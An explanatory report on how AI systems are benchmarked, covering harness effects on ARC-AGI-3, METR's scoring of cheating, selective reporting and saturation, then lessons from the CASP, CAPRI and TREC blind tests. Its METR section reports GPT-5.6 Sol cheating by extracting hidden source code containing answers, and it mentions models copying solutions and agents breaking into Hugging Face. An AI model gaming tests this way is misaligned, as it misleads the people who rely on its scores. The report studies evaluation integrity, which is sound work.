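On ARC-AGI-3, an agent plays unfamiliar abstract games without instructions, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for that model on the same partly private games, both published on its launch day in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% for $26,098 with ARC Prize's standard harness, and 99.9% for $18,817 with a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features. With the second harness, it still scored 96.7% when its reasoning effort was set to none.

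The difference comes mainly from what the model can remember. OpenAI had explained the mechanism five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output as before.

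Both of Astra's scores are valid because each measures a different AI system built on the same model. ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a like-for-like comparison between companies, whereas OpenAI recommends testing with the settings of its own products. The score obtained with those settings is more informative for a laboratory that plans to use OpenAI's products. A laboratory that writes its own software around the model may get a result that differs from both scores.

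Comparing scores from different harnesses causes confusion. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra's comparable score was 62.7%, still a very large gain. Comparisons between companies may be just as unreliable. Strands Agents, a vendor of harness software, claims that Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95% with its product, compared with the model's listed score of 30.16%. If that claim held up in an independent test on the private games, much of Astra's apparent lead over Opus 5 would be due to the harness.

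### One set of runs, three scores

The scoring rule can matter even more. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's *50% time horizon*. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need for tasks that the AI agent completes half the time. It does not measure how long the agent can keep running.

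METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR therefore calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
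| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is enormous. The first rule comes closest to what a laboratory needs, because an open research question has no hidden answer file to find. It may still be too harsh, because Cursor's result suggests that a model sometimes takes a shortcut on a task it could have solved properly.

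### Choosing which results to show

A developer can raise its published score by testing many versions of a model and reporting only the best one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, which rates models by users' votes between answers from unnamed models. The site allowed a few companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, to test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 Elo points.

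Part of such a gain can be real, since one of the ten versions may be better than the rest, but the remainder is luck. If all ten were equally good and each score contained a normally distributed random error with standard deviation σ, the highest score would on average be about 1.54σ above the true value. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports a test on the live site, which found that a company could gain an advantage by submitting multiple versions even when the underlying models were identical. A fresh set of votes on the chosen version would remove most of the luck, but somebody other than the company would have to require it.

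Developers also revise scores after publication. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra. The model's reported hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the score listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%, while Astra's stayed at 97.6%. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that its corrections gave the best estimate of available performance. Some changes went against OpenAI's interest, such as higher scores for two Anthropic models on a health benchmark, so the record does not establish manipulation.

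Such movements happen easily on small tests. Epoch AI keeps 41 Tier 4 problems private. The listed percentages fit a test of that size, which would make Fable 5.1's three scores 36, 32 and 34 problems out of 41. At 34 out of 41, the standard error is almost six percentage points, so a reader could not safely tell the three scores apart.

### Benchmarks that run out

When FrontierMath Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best models solved only a few percent of its problems. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6%. The early scores come from the original 50 problems and Astra's from the corrected set, but errors in the original problems can explain only a small part of such a large rise. Astra missed only one of the private problems, so the next model can hardly do better, and a perfect score would not show how much harder a problem it could have solved.

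Benchmarks saturated just as mathematicians began to use AI systems widely. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution. Mathematicians who use AI need to know whether a proof is sound, which they cannot learn from a test of final answers. Scientific American describes a more suitable test, in which paid experts met at Harvard for two days to grade proofs written by AI systems. They counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and easy to repair. Some proofs were borderline, so the final scores were slightly uncertain, and one participant called the grading painful and thankless. Grading of this kind can make a replacement for a saturated benchmark far more expensive to run than the original.

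### Does the score mean what its name suggests?

A benchmark can be free of all these faults and still lack construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what it claims to. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

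These percentages are approximate. Two people reviewed a sample of the papers, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review also stops at 2024, before most of the agent benchmarks described above appeared. It mainly records whether a paper gave evidence of validity, but a benchmark may be valid even if its makers never checked.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out how to check. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should rise and fall together (*convergent validity*), and the pattern of correlations should separate them from tests of other abilities (*discriminant validity*). The simplest model of this kind has the form

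x = a + bθ + e,

where x is a system's score on one benchmark, θ is its underlying ability, a is the benchmark's baseline, b is how strongly the benchmark depends on the ability, and e is error plus whatever is peculiar to that benchmark. A single benchmark cannot separate θ from e. Several can, provided that the same systems have taken them all.

Experts can misjudge what a benchmark score shows about a model's ability. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25% on FrontierMath, and the next day the benchmark's lead mathematician said he expected it to easily win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, the smaller o3-mini came close to that score but was nowhere near olympiad standard. Newer models are far stronger, but a laboratory could easily make the same mistake by assuming that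 a model with a high score on expert problems will do well on the laboratory's own problems.

### Which failures would a better paper cure?

Authors could prevent some of these failures by being more careful when they publish. Other failures develop after publication or depend on who holds the benchmark questions and who reports the results.

| Failure | Would a better one-off paper cure it? | What else it needs |
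|---|---|---|
| Vague definition or no uncertainty estimate | Yes | Little |
| Undisclosed harness or scoring rule | Largely | Upkeep, as harnesses and shortcuts change |
| Leakage in a researcher's own model | Largely, if others can rerun it | Someone to do the rerun |
| Faulty questions or tests | Partly | Upkeep, to find and correct the rest |
| Answers in training data or within an agent's reach | No | Custody of questions and control of the test environment |
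| Saturation | No | Upkeep, through harder tasks |
| Selective reporting | No | Independence from the developer |

Even a careful review can leave faulty questions in a benchmark. Three experts reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified, yet OpenAI found many of the remaining faults only after models had become good enough for their failures to look suspicious. The makers of a benchmark, or somebody else, therefore need to check it again as AI systems improve.

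In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues argue that standards for testing AI need regular revision, partly because test questions are increasingly likely to leak into training data. They warn that fixed standards could even do harm in a field that changes so quickly.

Keeping benchmark questions private also prevents outsiders from correcting them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes private evaluators as organisations that hide some or all of their testing process, so users have to trust them. FrontierMath's errors remained until its own maintainer looked for them, and OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to part of it. A possible compromise is to publish questions after they are no longer used for scoring, so that outsiders can at least judge the quality of past tests.

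Even outside evaluators find it hard to be independent. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information. METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Does competition correct the errors fast enough?

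A sceptic of standing programmes could point out that nobody had to order these corrections. Epoch AI repaired its own benchmark. OpenAI discredited a test it had helped to create, then withdrew its support for the replacement less than five months after recommending it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that models copied solutions. ARC Prize now publishes results from both kinds of harness. Journalists noticed the shifting scores in OpenAI's announcement within a day.

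Academic and nonprofit groups also contribute. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the group reproduced OpenAI's reported scores for GPT-5.4 and repaired faults in a shared testing framework. Correction may also be getting cheaper, as OpenAI says that AI agents can now find benchmark faults that were previously too expensive to look for.

This is good evidence that competition finds errors in famous benchmarks, sometimes within months, but researchers may rely on the faulty scores in the meantime. SWE-bench Verified was in wide use for 18 months before OpenAI rejected it, and a laboratory that chose a coding system during that time had no reliable way to know how much to discount its scores. Reproducing a score offers limited protection, since two groups that run the same faulty tests will get the same faulty result.

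Companies also have more reason to look for errors that lower their own models' scores than for errors that raise them. OpenAI looked into the ARC-AGI-3 harness because its models' scores seemed too low, and it audited SWE-bench Verified by examining tasks its model had failed. Both inquiries were justified, and both were likely to find faults that made models look worse than they were. Rivals have the opposite incentive, as Cursor's study of an Anthropic model suggests, but they cannot see another company's training data or the versions it tested privately and never released.

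The larger problem for science is that every correction described here concerns mathematics, programming or abstract games, where a high score helps to sell a model. A test of neuroimaging or battery chemistry brings much less publicity, so rivals have little reason to spend months of expert time auditing it. The neuroimaging group cannot count on them to find the errors in the one benchmark that covers its work.

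## What did thirty years of blind tests in protein structure prediction teach?

In 1994, researchers in protein structure prediction set up a blind test of their own methods, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which has taken place every two years since. In 2020, CASP provided the evidence that an AI system had come close to experimental accuracy for single proteins.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can work out the shape with X-rays, electron microscopes or magnetic resonance, but the experiments are slow and sometimes fail. Predictors try to calculate the shape from the sequence of amino acids. In the early rounds of the blind tests, assessors asked whether the predictions were useful at all. Now they mostly ask how close the field is to no longer needing experiments,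 according to Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*.

### How a round works

At the start of a round, the organisers ask laboratories that are about to solve a structure to offer it as a target. They also ask them to keep it out of papers, preprints, conference material and the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of molecular structures, until the predictions are in. For CASP17, the 2026 round, the call for targets set deadlines of 10 July for offers and 1 September for the experimental data. A laboratory that has already deposited a structure in the PDB under embargo can offer it by flagging the entry. In return, the organisers invite laboratories that supply targets to co-author a paper on them. Fifty-six groups from 15 countries supplied 101 targets for CASP16, the 2024 round.

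The organisers then post the sequences online over about three months. They now post most complexes (several molecules bound together) in two stages. In the first stage, predictors aren't told how many copies of each molecule the complex contains, which scientists often don't know either. In CASP16, the organisers released that information two weeks later and collected a second set of predictions (Kryshtafovych, Milostan and colleagues, 2025, *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024*). Comparing the two sets shows how much the predictors relied on that information.

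Anyone may enter CASP. Expert groups can apply their own judgment to each target, while servers must return predictions automatically and on a shorter deadline. By early June 2026, 195 expert groups and 74 servers had registered for CASP17 (CASP, 2026). An entrant can usually submit up to five models of a target and marks one as its first choice. Entrants also estimate the accuracy of their own models, because a structure is of little use if researchers can't tell which parts to trust.

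Software at the University of California, Davis, compares each model with the experimental structure and gives the assessors the results without the entrants' names. The assessors are outside specialists. The rules for the latest round bar them from competing in the part they assess and bar entrants from contacting them directly (CASP, 2026). Anonymity matters even though a program calculates the scores, because the assessors decide which measures to emphasise and how to combine them, and an assessor who knew the entrants' names could make those choices in a friend's favour.

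The numerical results go online shortly before a conference, where the groups with the most accurate models and the most interesting methods give talks. A group that hasn't submitted a description of its method cannot speak, which discourages companies from entering only for the publicity. The assessors then publish their findings in a special issue of the journal *Proteins*, alongside papers by some of the entrants.

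### The score

For single proteins, the best-known measure is the Global Distance Test total score, or GDT_TS. UVA Research Computing's *CASP Competitions* describes it as the percentage of α-carbons, the central carbon atoms of the amino acids, that lie within a threshold distance of their positions in the experimental structure. The score averages four such percentages:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4,

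where P₁ is the percentage within 1 ångström after a program has laid one structure over the other, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring α-carbons in a chain are just under 4 ångströms apart. If 30% of the α-carbons lie within 1 ångström, 60% within 2, 80% within 4 and 90% within 8, the score is (30 + 60 + 80 + 90) / 4 = 65.

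An atom within 1 ångström counts in all four percentages, while an atom 6 ångströms away counts only in the last. The score therefore rewards precision but gives some credit for a roughly correct shape. One badly placed loop, which could dominate an average of squared distances, also has a limited effect on the score.

A single number hides some differences between models. A model with percentages of 50, 60, 70 and 80 would also score 65, although it places more of the protein precisely and leaves twice as much more than 8 ångströms out of place. Assessors use other measures to tell such models apart. Before CASP16, assessors and organisers cut the number of evaluation tools from more than 30 to 20, dropping those that were rarely used or too coarse for current methods.

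### AlphaFold, and a test that ran out of room

Google DeepMind's first AlphaFold entered CASP in 2018 and came top on the hardest targets. In that round, entrants computed the folds of most proteins correctly for the first time. The organisers' next grant application still described models as seldom competitive with experiment. In 2020, when AlphaFold 2 entered, the median GDT_TS of the best model for each target passed 90. John Moult, who co-founded and chairs CASP, called the improvement "just astonishing" in The Scientist's *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold 2.

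At CASP, everyone worked from the same sequences before the structures were public, and people outside DeepMind did the scoring. If DeepMind had instead reported high accuracy on structures already in the PDB, rivals would have had good reason to suspect that those structures had leaked into the training data. The blind test left little to dispute about DeepMind's result except how far it would extend to other molecules.

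The best scores for single proteins rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues attribute the plateau mainly to errors in the experiments. For three of the CASP16 targets, an assessor suggested improvements to the experimental structure after comparing it with the computed models. In *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025) also consider single-protein prediction largely solved.

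CASP's organisers changed the questions after 2020. They dropped three categories in which further testing had little value and added RNA, drug-like molecules bound to proteins, and molecules that switch between several shapes. A fixed benchmark would have stopped being useful by then, as HumanEval did. For CASP17, the organisers told laboratories that a structure AlphaFold 3 can already predict well is probably too easy to use as a test.

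This policy keeps the test useful to developers, but it makes the scores harder for anyone else to interpret. A CASP17 score is weak evidence of how a method would do on an ordinary protein. Comparisons with AlphaFold 3 also become unfair. The organisers prefer targets on which it fails, so a different method of equal overall quality would tend to look better. The choice of targets also affects comparisons over time. Scores for protein complexes rose between 2022 and 2024, but the assessors thought that easier targets might explain part of the gain.

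### What CASP16 found unsolved

The assessors scored models of protein complexes on how well they reproduced the contacts between the component proteins, and the best models averaged only about 0.8 out of 1. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classifies more than 30% of the targets as highly challenging and reports that each group got only about a quarter of those right.

The structures of antibodies bound to their targets were especially difficult to predict. Prediction methods rely on traces that two proteins evolved together, and an antibody and the molecule it binds leave none. One group did unusually well by combining AlphaFold with an older physics-based method, but its scores were still poor on three of the eight test cases. With only eight cases, one more success would have raised the success rate by 12.5 percentage points, so the result is promising but tentative.

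In CASP16, deep learning, the family of methods that includes AlphaFold, predicted RNA structures no better than traditional methods did, although some developers had published claims that it had solved the problem. Almost every predicted RNA structure was poor unless a related structure was available to copy from. Predictions were also weak for molecules that take several shapes. For drug-like molecules, deep learning clearly beat the older methods but often fell short of experimental accuracy, even though the targets were relatively easy.

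The CASP17 conference opened in Rome on 30 November 2026. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported the same day that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin had placed first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes such as antibodies with their targets. The team's system runs several prediction engines on a very large supercomputer to generate candidate structures, then selects the best.

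The report comes from the supercomputing centre itself and gives ranks without scores. A team can come first on immune complexes and still get most of them wrong, so the ranking doesn't show whether the gap that CASP16 found has closed. It also doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the method and how much from computing power.

General language models are now being applied to protein problems too. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's latest models match or beat specialised ones on most of the protein tasks it tried, but are clearly weak at predicting complete structures. These are mostly OpenAI's own tests. For structure prediction, at least, anyone who doubts the results can ask the company to enter the next CASP.

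### What it costs, and who paid

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) was the main public funder. Its grant record, *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* (2023), lists an award of $638,990 to the University of California, Davis, for that year, and the records for 2021 and 2024 list the same amount. The money paid for collecting and checking targets, handling submissions, calculating scores and supporting the assessors.

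Two years of the grant come to about $1.28 million. For CASP16, that is roughly $12,700 per target, or $10 for each of about 128,000 submissions. This is cheap for AI evaluation, where testing a single model on Terminal-Bench-Science costs thousands of dollars, but it excludes most of the real cost. Other grants and companies pay for the experiments that provide the answers, entrants pay for their own computing, and home institutions presumably pay for much of the assessors' time.

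Even after thirty years of results, this modest budget was not secure. The grant's project period ended on 31 May 2025. *Science* reported in July that emergency support would run out on 8 August, and STAT reported at the end of that month that Google DeepMind would make a one-time gift of undisclosed size, enough for about twelve months. Both reports were quoted by boboviz (2025) on the message board of Rosetta@home, a volunteer computing project that works on protein structure.

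One year of funding from August 2025 would have run out around the end of the CASP17 prediction season, before the assessment and the conference were paid for. The round went ahead anyway. CASP's website names the NIH's National Institute of General Medical Sciences as its sponsor, which could mean that public funding has resumed or that the notice is out of date.

The gift made CASP dependent, at least for a time, on a company whose systems it tests. Most CASP16 entrants built on some version of AlphaFold, and Jumper sits on CASP's scientific advisory board. The procedure limits what a donor could do, because dozens of outside laboratories supply the answers and assessors see results without names. A donor might still influence which categories the organisers choose, and it can decide not to give again. Scientific American has since reported the break-up of the AlphaFold team, so DeepMind's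 interest in the subject may not last. CASP shows that a respected test can come within weeks of closing for lack of a sum that is small by the standards of the field it serves. A later section discusses who should pay for such programmes.

### Which conditions made it work?

CASP had a steady supply of answers that nobody outside a few laboratories had seen. It collected about 1,300 targets in its first sixteen rounds, an average of 81 per round. Structural biologists were going to solve and publish these structures anyway, so CASP only had to ask them to delay publication by a few weeks or months. The supply is less secure now that the organisers want only difficult structures.

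CASP also had a measure that rivals accepted. Measuring how close each atom is to its correct position leaves little room for opinion, and assessors apply the previous round's criteria alongside any new ones where they can. Each target also provides a lot of information. A protein with 300 amino acids gives 300 distances, whereas a hypothesis that turns out true or false gives one result. Suppose one AI system gets 60% of yes-or-no questions right and another gets 70%. Treating their answers as independent, an evaluator would need about 350 questions per system, more than three times the number of targets in CASP16, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

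The assessors had credibility because they were specialists in the field who had given up the chance to compete in the category they judged. Without that credibility, the losing groups could have dismissed the verdict. Running costs were also low enough that one ordinary research grant could sustain the organisation for years.

It is hard to say how much these conditions contributed to AlphaFold, since nobody can rerun the history of the field without CASP. The RNA results suggest some caution about giving them too much credit. The same organisers tested RNA predictions with a similar procedure, though for fewer rounds, and deep learning still failed. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues think the main reason is that the PDB contains far fewer RNA structures to learn from. A blind test can show whether a field has made progress, and may direct effort towards its failures, but it cannot replace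 the data that a method needs.

### Three programmes with weaker conditions

CAPRI, the Critical Assessment of Predicted Interactions, has tested predictions of how proteins bind to each other since the early 2000s. It has had far fewer experimental structures to test against than CASP, because laboratories solve fewer complexes than single proteins. It has completed 59 rounds with just over 300 targets, or about five per round. Since 2014 it has run joint experiments with CASP, which give CAPRI more targets and CASP a second team of assessors.

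CAPRI also separates two skills that most tests combine, generating good models and recognizing them. Predictors can submit up to 100 models of a target, and separate groups of "scorers" then try to pick the good ones from the pool without knowing the answer. *Impact of AlphaFold on Structure Prediction of Protein Complexes*, by Lensink, Brysbaert and colleagues, lists the number of groups in each role in its supplement. A method that generates one correct model and 99 wrong ones is useful only to someone who can identify the correct one, and the same is true of an AI scientist that proposes a hundred hypotheses.

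CAMEO (Continuous Automated Model Evaluation) addressed CASP's slow schedule by testing prediction servers every week. The PDB publishes the sequences of forthcoming structures a few days before the structures themselves, so CAMEO could send the sequences to the servers and score their predictions automatically once the structures appeared. It needed no special agreement with laboratories and gave developers results almost at once, but it could use only the structures the PDB was about to release, and it had no independent assessors to investigate odd results. *Engaging the Community* (Elofsson, Kretsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the special interest groups that CASP set up in 2023 to help fill the long gaps between its rounds. These groups hold online seminars but don't test anything.

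Blind testing proved hardest in drug discovery. Several programmes, most notably D3R, ran blind challenges on how small molecules bind to proteins, and all have since closed. CASP took up the subject in 2022, but none of its targets that year bore directly on drug design. It did not obtain suitable sets until 2024, when it received three from Hoffmann-La Roche and one from Idorsia Pharmaceuticals, with more than 200 protein–molecule complexes in total.

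Kryshtafovych, Milostan and colleagues don't explain why the earlier challenges ended. One likely obstacle is that companies own many of the best answers and have commercial reasons to keep them private. An academic crystallographer loses very little by giving CASP a structure a few months before publication, but a drug company may be giving away information about a product. The data it is most likely to release are on proteins that are already well studied. The CASP16 sets covered such proteins, which is partly why the targets were relatively easy.

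### Where the format could carry over to AI scientists

The best candidates for similar blind tests are experiments that others are already funding and that will produce results within months. An organiser could collect the designs of these experiments, ask AI systems to predict the results with stated probabilities, and score the predictions when the measurements come in. Laboratories that measure the properties of new materials or the effects of mutations could supply many questions. They would have to promise confidentiality, as CASP requires, and would need an incentive such as co-authorship.

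CASP's separate entries for expert groups and automatic servers would be particularly worth copying, because comparing them shows how much human judgment adds. For much of CASP's history the expert groups did better, but in 2024 the top individual entrant for single proteins was a server. A similar test of AI scientists could have one track for systems working alone and another for systems working with people, which would make King's log of human interventions easier to interpret.

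Keeping the answers secret would be harder than it was in 1994. The structures of some CASP targets are already on the PDB's computers, under embargo, while predictors work on them. This is adequate when the entrants are academic groups with reputations to lose, but it looks less safe now that AI agents have broken into Hugging Face. Organisers could prefer questions whose answers have not yet been measured, so that there is no result for an agent to steal.

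Blind tests will not work for much of what an AI scientist is meant to do, because the answer will not be known in time or because no single measurement could provide it.

| What the system produces | What would settle it | How well the format fits |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted result of an experiment under way | The measurement, within weeks or months | Well |
| Predicted outcome of a long clinical study | The study's result, often years later | Well in principle, but too late for choosing a system |
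| Choice of the best candidates from a list | Tests of the chosen candidates and of some rejected ones | Partly, if someone pays for the extra tests |
| New explanation of a known effect | Several experiments that could each rule out a rival explanation | Poorly |
| Choice of a question worth studying | The later course of the field | Not at all |

The extra tests in the third row are needed to tell whether the system chose well. If a laboratory tests only the ten molecules that a system recommends and three of them work, any other ten on the list might have done just as well. Testing a random sample of the rejected molecules would settle the question, but nobody would otherwise do these experiments, so the organisers could not keep costs down as CASP did, by using results from experiments that were already being done.

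When answers arrive at different speeds, the slowest can delay publication of the rest, as in genomics. CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, tests predictions about the effects of genetic variation. In Andreoletti (2025), *Register now, CAGI conference, December 6-8, 2025*, the organisers announced assessments of eight challenges at the meeting. Another challenge, on families with rare diseases, was still running outside the normal cycle, and the collected papers would have to wait for it. Such delays are tolerable for a programme meant to follow a field over decades, but they are a more serious problem for a laboratory that must choose between AI systems this year.

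The closest substitute for a blind test of new explanations and the choice of questions is the shadow evaluation by Kirgis and colleagues, in which authors grade AI work on their own unpublished question. Like CASP, it uses unseen material, but it has no agreed measure or neutral assessors. More graders and papers would reduce the influence of any one person's taste, but the grades would still be opinions.

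The neuroimaging group could use the CASP format for part of its decision. If its volunteers return for regular scans, it could store each candidate system's dated predictions of the next set of brain measurements and score them when the scans arrive. The results would show which system forecasts best on the group's own data. If a system also explained why some volunteers decline faster than others, the group might wait years to find out whether the explanation was right, and by then the developer would probably have withdrawn the model.

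## What do testing programmes in search, weather forecasting and measurement show?

CASP can score a prediction against an experiment, but search has no equivalent answer because a document's usefulness depends on what the searcher wanted. Nobody can judge a million documents by reading them all, so the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 1992, tests search systems with a limited number of human judgments. Weather services can check forecasts against new observations every day, and they use these checks to decide when a new forecasting model is ready. Measurement laboratories also test their own reliability by checking whether different laboratories get the same result from the same sample.

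### How TREC judges search systems

Before TREC, researchers tested search systems on small collections, the largest popular one holding about 12,000 documents, and had no standard way to compare results. Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010), in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST’s Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, trace the programme to Donna Harman, a NIST researcher who built a much larger collection for DARPA, the US defence research agency, and persuaded the agency to share it. The first TREC used about 750,000 documents.

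TREC consists of "tracks", each devoted to one kind of search problem. A cycle runs from February to November, according to TREC's *Call for Participation* for 2026. For the 2027 cycle, TREC required a new proposal for every current track that was to continue. Unlike a fixed benchmark, this process gives the organisers a regular chance to drop tasks that people no longer learn much from.

A TREC test collection consists of documents, a set of "topics" describing what a searcher wants, and judgments of which documents are relevant to each topic. The judgments take the most work. The 1999 collection, TREC-8, had about 525,000 documents and 50 topics, so judging every document for every topic would have taken about 26 million decisions.

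TREC uses *pooling*. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) describes how it worked in 1999. Forty-one participants submitted 129 runs, each consisting of one system's ranked lists of documents for all the topics. For each topic, NIST merged the top 100 documents from each of 71 runs into a pool. Assessors judged every document in the pools, 86,830 across all topics, and NIST treated the rest of the collection as irrelevant.

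That last assumption is reasonable if the pooled systems are good and varied enough to find nearly all the relevant documents. But it can disadvantage a later system that searches differently. Suppose a new system returns ten documents, six of them relevant, but the assessors judged only four of the six. Its measured precision is 40% instead of 60%, so it would rank below an older system that also returns ten documents and scores 50% because five are relevant and all five were judged.

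*Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) reports a severe case in a 2005 collection of about a million news stories. One run used queries built from documents judged relevant to the same topics in an earlier collection, and it found 405 relevant documents that no other run contributed to the pool. Buckley and colleagues removed those documents from the relevant set and recalculated the run's score, as if it had arrived after the judging. Its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as relevant documents move up the list, fell by about 24%, from 0.266 to 0.202. The second-largest fall was 12%, and no other run lost more than 8%, so the penalty was largest for the most unusual system.

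The cause was the size of the collection. Most search systems rank documents containing the words of the topic's title highest. In a large collection, these documents fill the pool, so assessors never see relevant documents that use other words.

Deeper pools can last much longer. Voorhees and colleagues went back to the 1999 collection with three systems based on neural networks, a technique that became common in search long after NIST built it. Assessors judged 3,842 more documents, found by the new systems and by older runs left out of the original pools, and only 158 were relevant. The researchers then ranked 134 runs with the old judgments and again with the expanded set. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ,

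τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

where C is the number of pairs of runs that keep their order and D the number that swap. The value for mean average precision was 0.993, which means that about 30 of the 8,911 possible pairs changed places.

Voorhees and colleagues attribute their result to the large judging budget and the human searchers who contributed to the original pools. The result is reassuring about using the old judgments to evaluate new techniques, but a system far better than everything in the pools would be a harder test. The neural systems were competitive but not the best of their day, ranking 52nd, 85th and 96th out of 134.

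A test collection can also wear out from overuse. For *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had new assessors rejudge documents from a popular 2019 TREC collection. They often disagreed with the original assessors, yet the ranking of the systems stayed much the same (τ = 0.897), as earlier studies had found. But some recent models dropped considerably. Parry and colleagues also scored the human assessors as if they were search systems, and estimated a reasonable ceiling of about 0.81 out of 1. The leading systems already scored 0.78 to 0.80. Scores above that ceiling may only show that a system has learned the original assessors' preferences.

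### Judging answers written by AI

*The 34th Text REtrieval Conference* (Soboroff and Awad, 2026) documents the 2025 edition of TREC, which included tests of language models that search and then write an answer. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these tests. Participants received 105 requests, each a few sentences long, and returned answers of up to 400 words with a citation for each sentence. Two AI systems rarely write identical answers, so evaluators cannot simply pool answers and reuse the judgments. Instead, they break the relevant documents into small facts, called nuggets, and check which of these an answer contains. They also check whether each cited document supports the sentence that cites it.

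Nuggets let evaluators score an answer nobody has seen before, but they still have the weakness of pooling, because a later system gets no credit for a correct fact that is missing from the judged documents.

Human judging is also difficult to sustain on this scale. Another 2025 track asked participants to predict which of many language models would answer a question best. According to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026), the organisers had planned to pool answers from the top-ranked models and have NIST assessors label them. Instead, NIST wrote reference answers for 37 of the 50 questions, and GPT-5 compared every model's answer with them. This method can score any number of models, including later ones, but its results depend on a company's model, which may make errors and which the company may withdraw.

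### What TREC cost, and what people thought it was worth

NIST commissioned the research institute RTI International to estimate TREC's costs and benefits from 1991 to 2009. Rowe and colleagues put the cost of running it at $29.0 million in 2009 dollars, or about $1.5 million a year. (One passage of their report gives $41.7 million, but the yearly figures add up to the lower amount.) US government agencies paid all but $1.9 million. Researchers who answered a survey put the benefits to their organisations at $105 million, and Rowe and colleagues extrapolated this to $153 million to include organisations that had not answered. After discounting at 7% a year, the benefits were 3.35 to 5.07 times the costs.

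The benefit figures come from a bidding game. Rowe and colleagues had first considered asking how much time and money TREC had saved, but researchers couldn't say what they would have done without it. The survey instead asked whether TREC had been worth at least a certain sum to the respondent's organisation. The sum was

Y = (M + N × R × V × P) × X,

where M is the yearly fee for joining a data consortium, N the number of staff doing search research, R the share of them the respondent could speak for, V the yearly cost of one employee, P a percentage that changes during the game, and X the number of years the organisation had used TREC.

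A company might have ten such researchers, all known to the respondent, and have used TREC for five years. In the survey, M was about $200,000 for companies and V about $146,000, and P started at 50%. The respondent would therefore first have to say whether TREC had contributed at least $4.7 million. A yes would raise the sum to $6.1 million and a no would lower it to $2.8 million, and the questions would continue until the respondent changed their answer.

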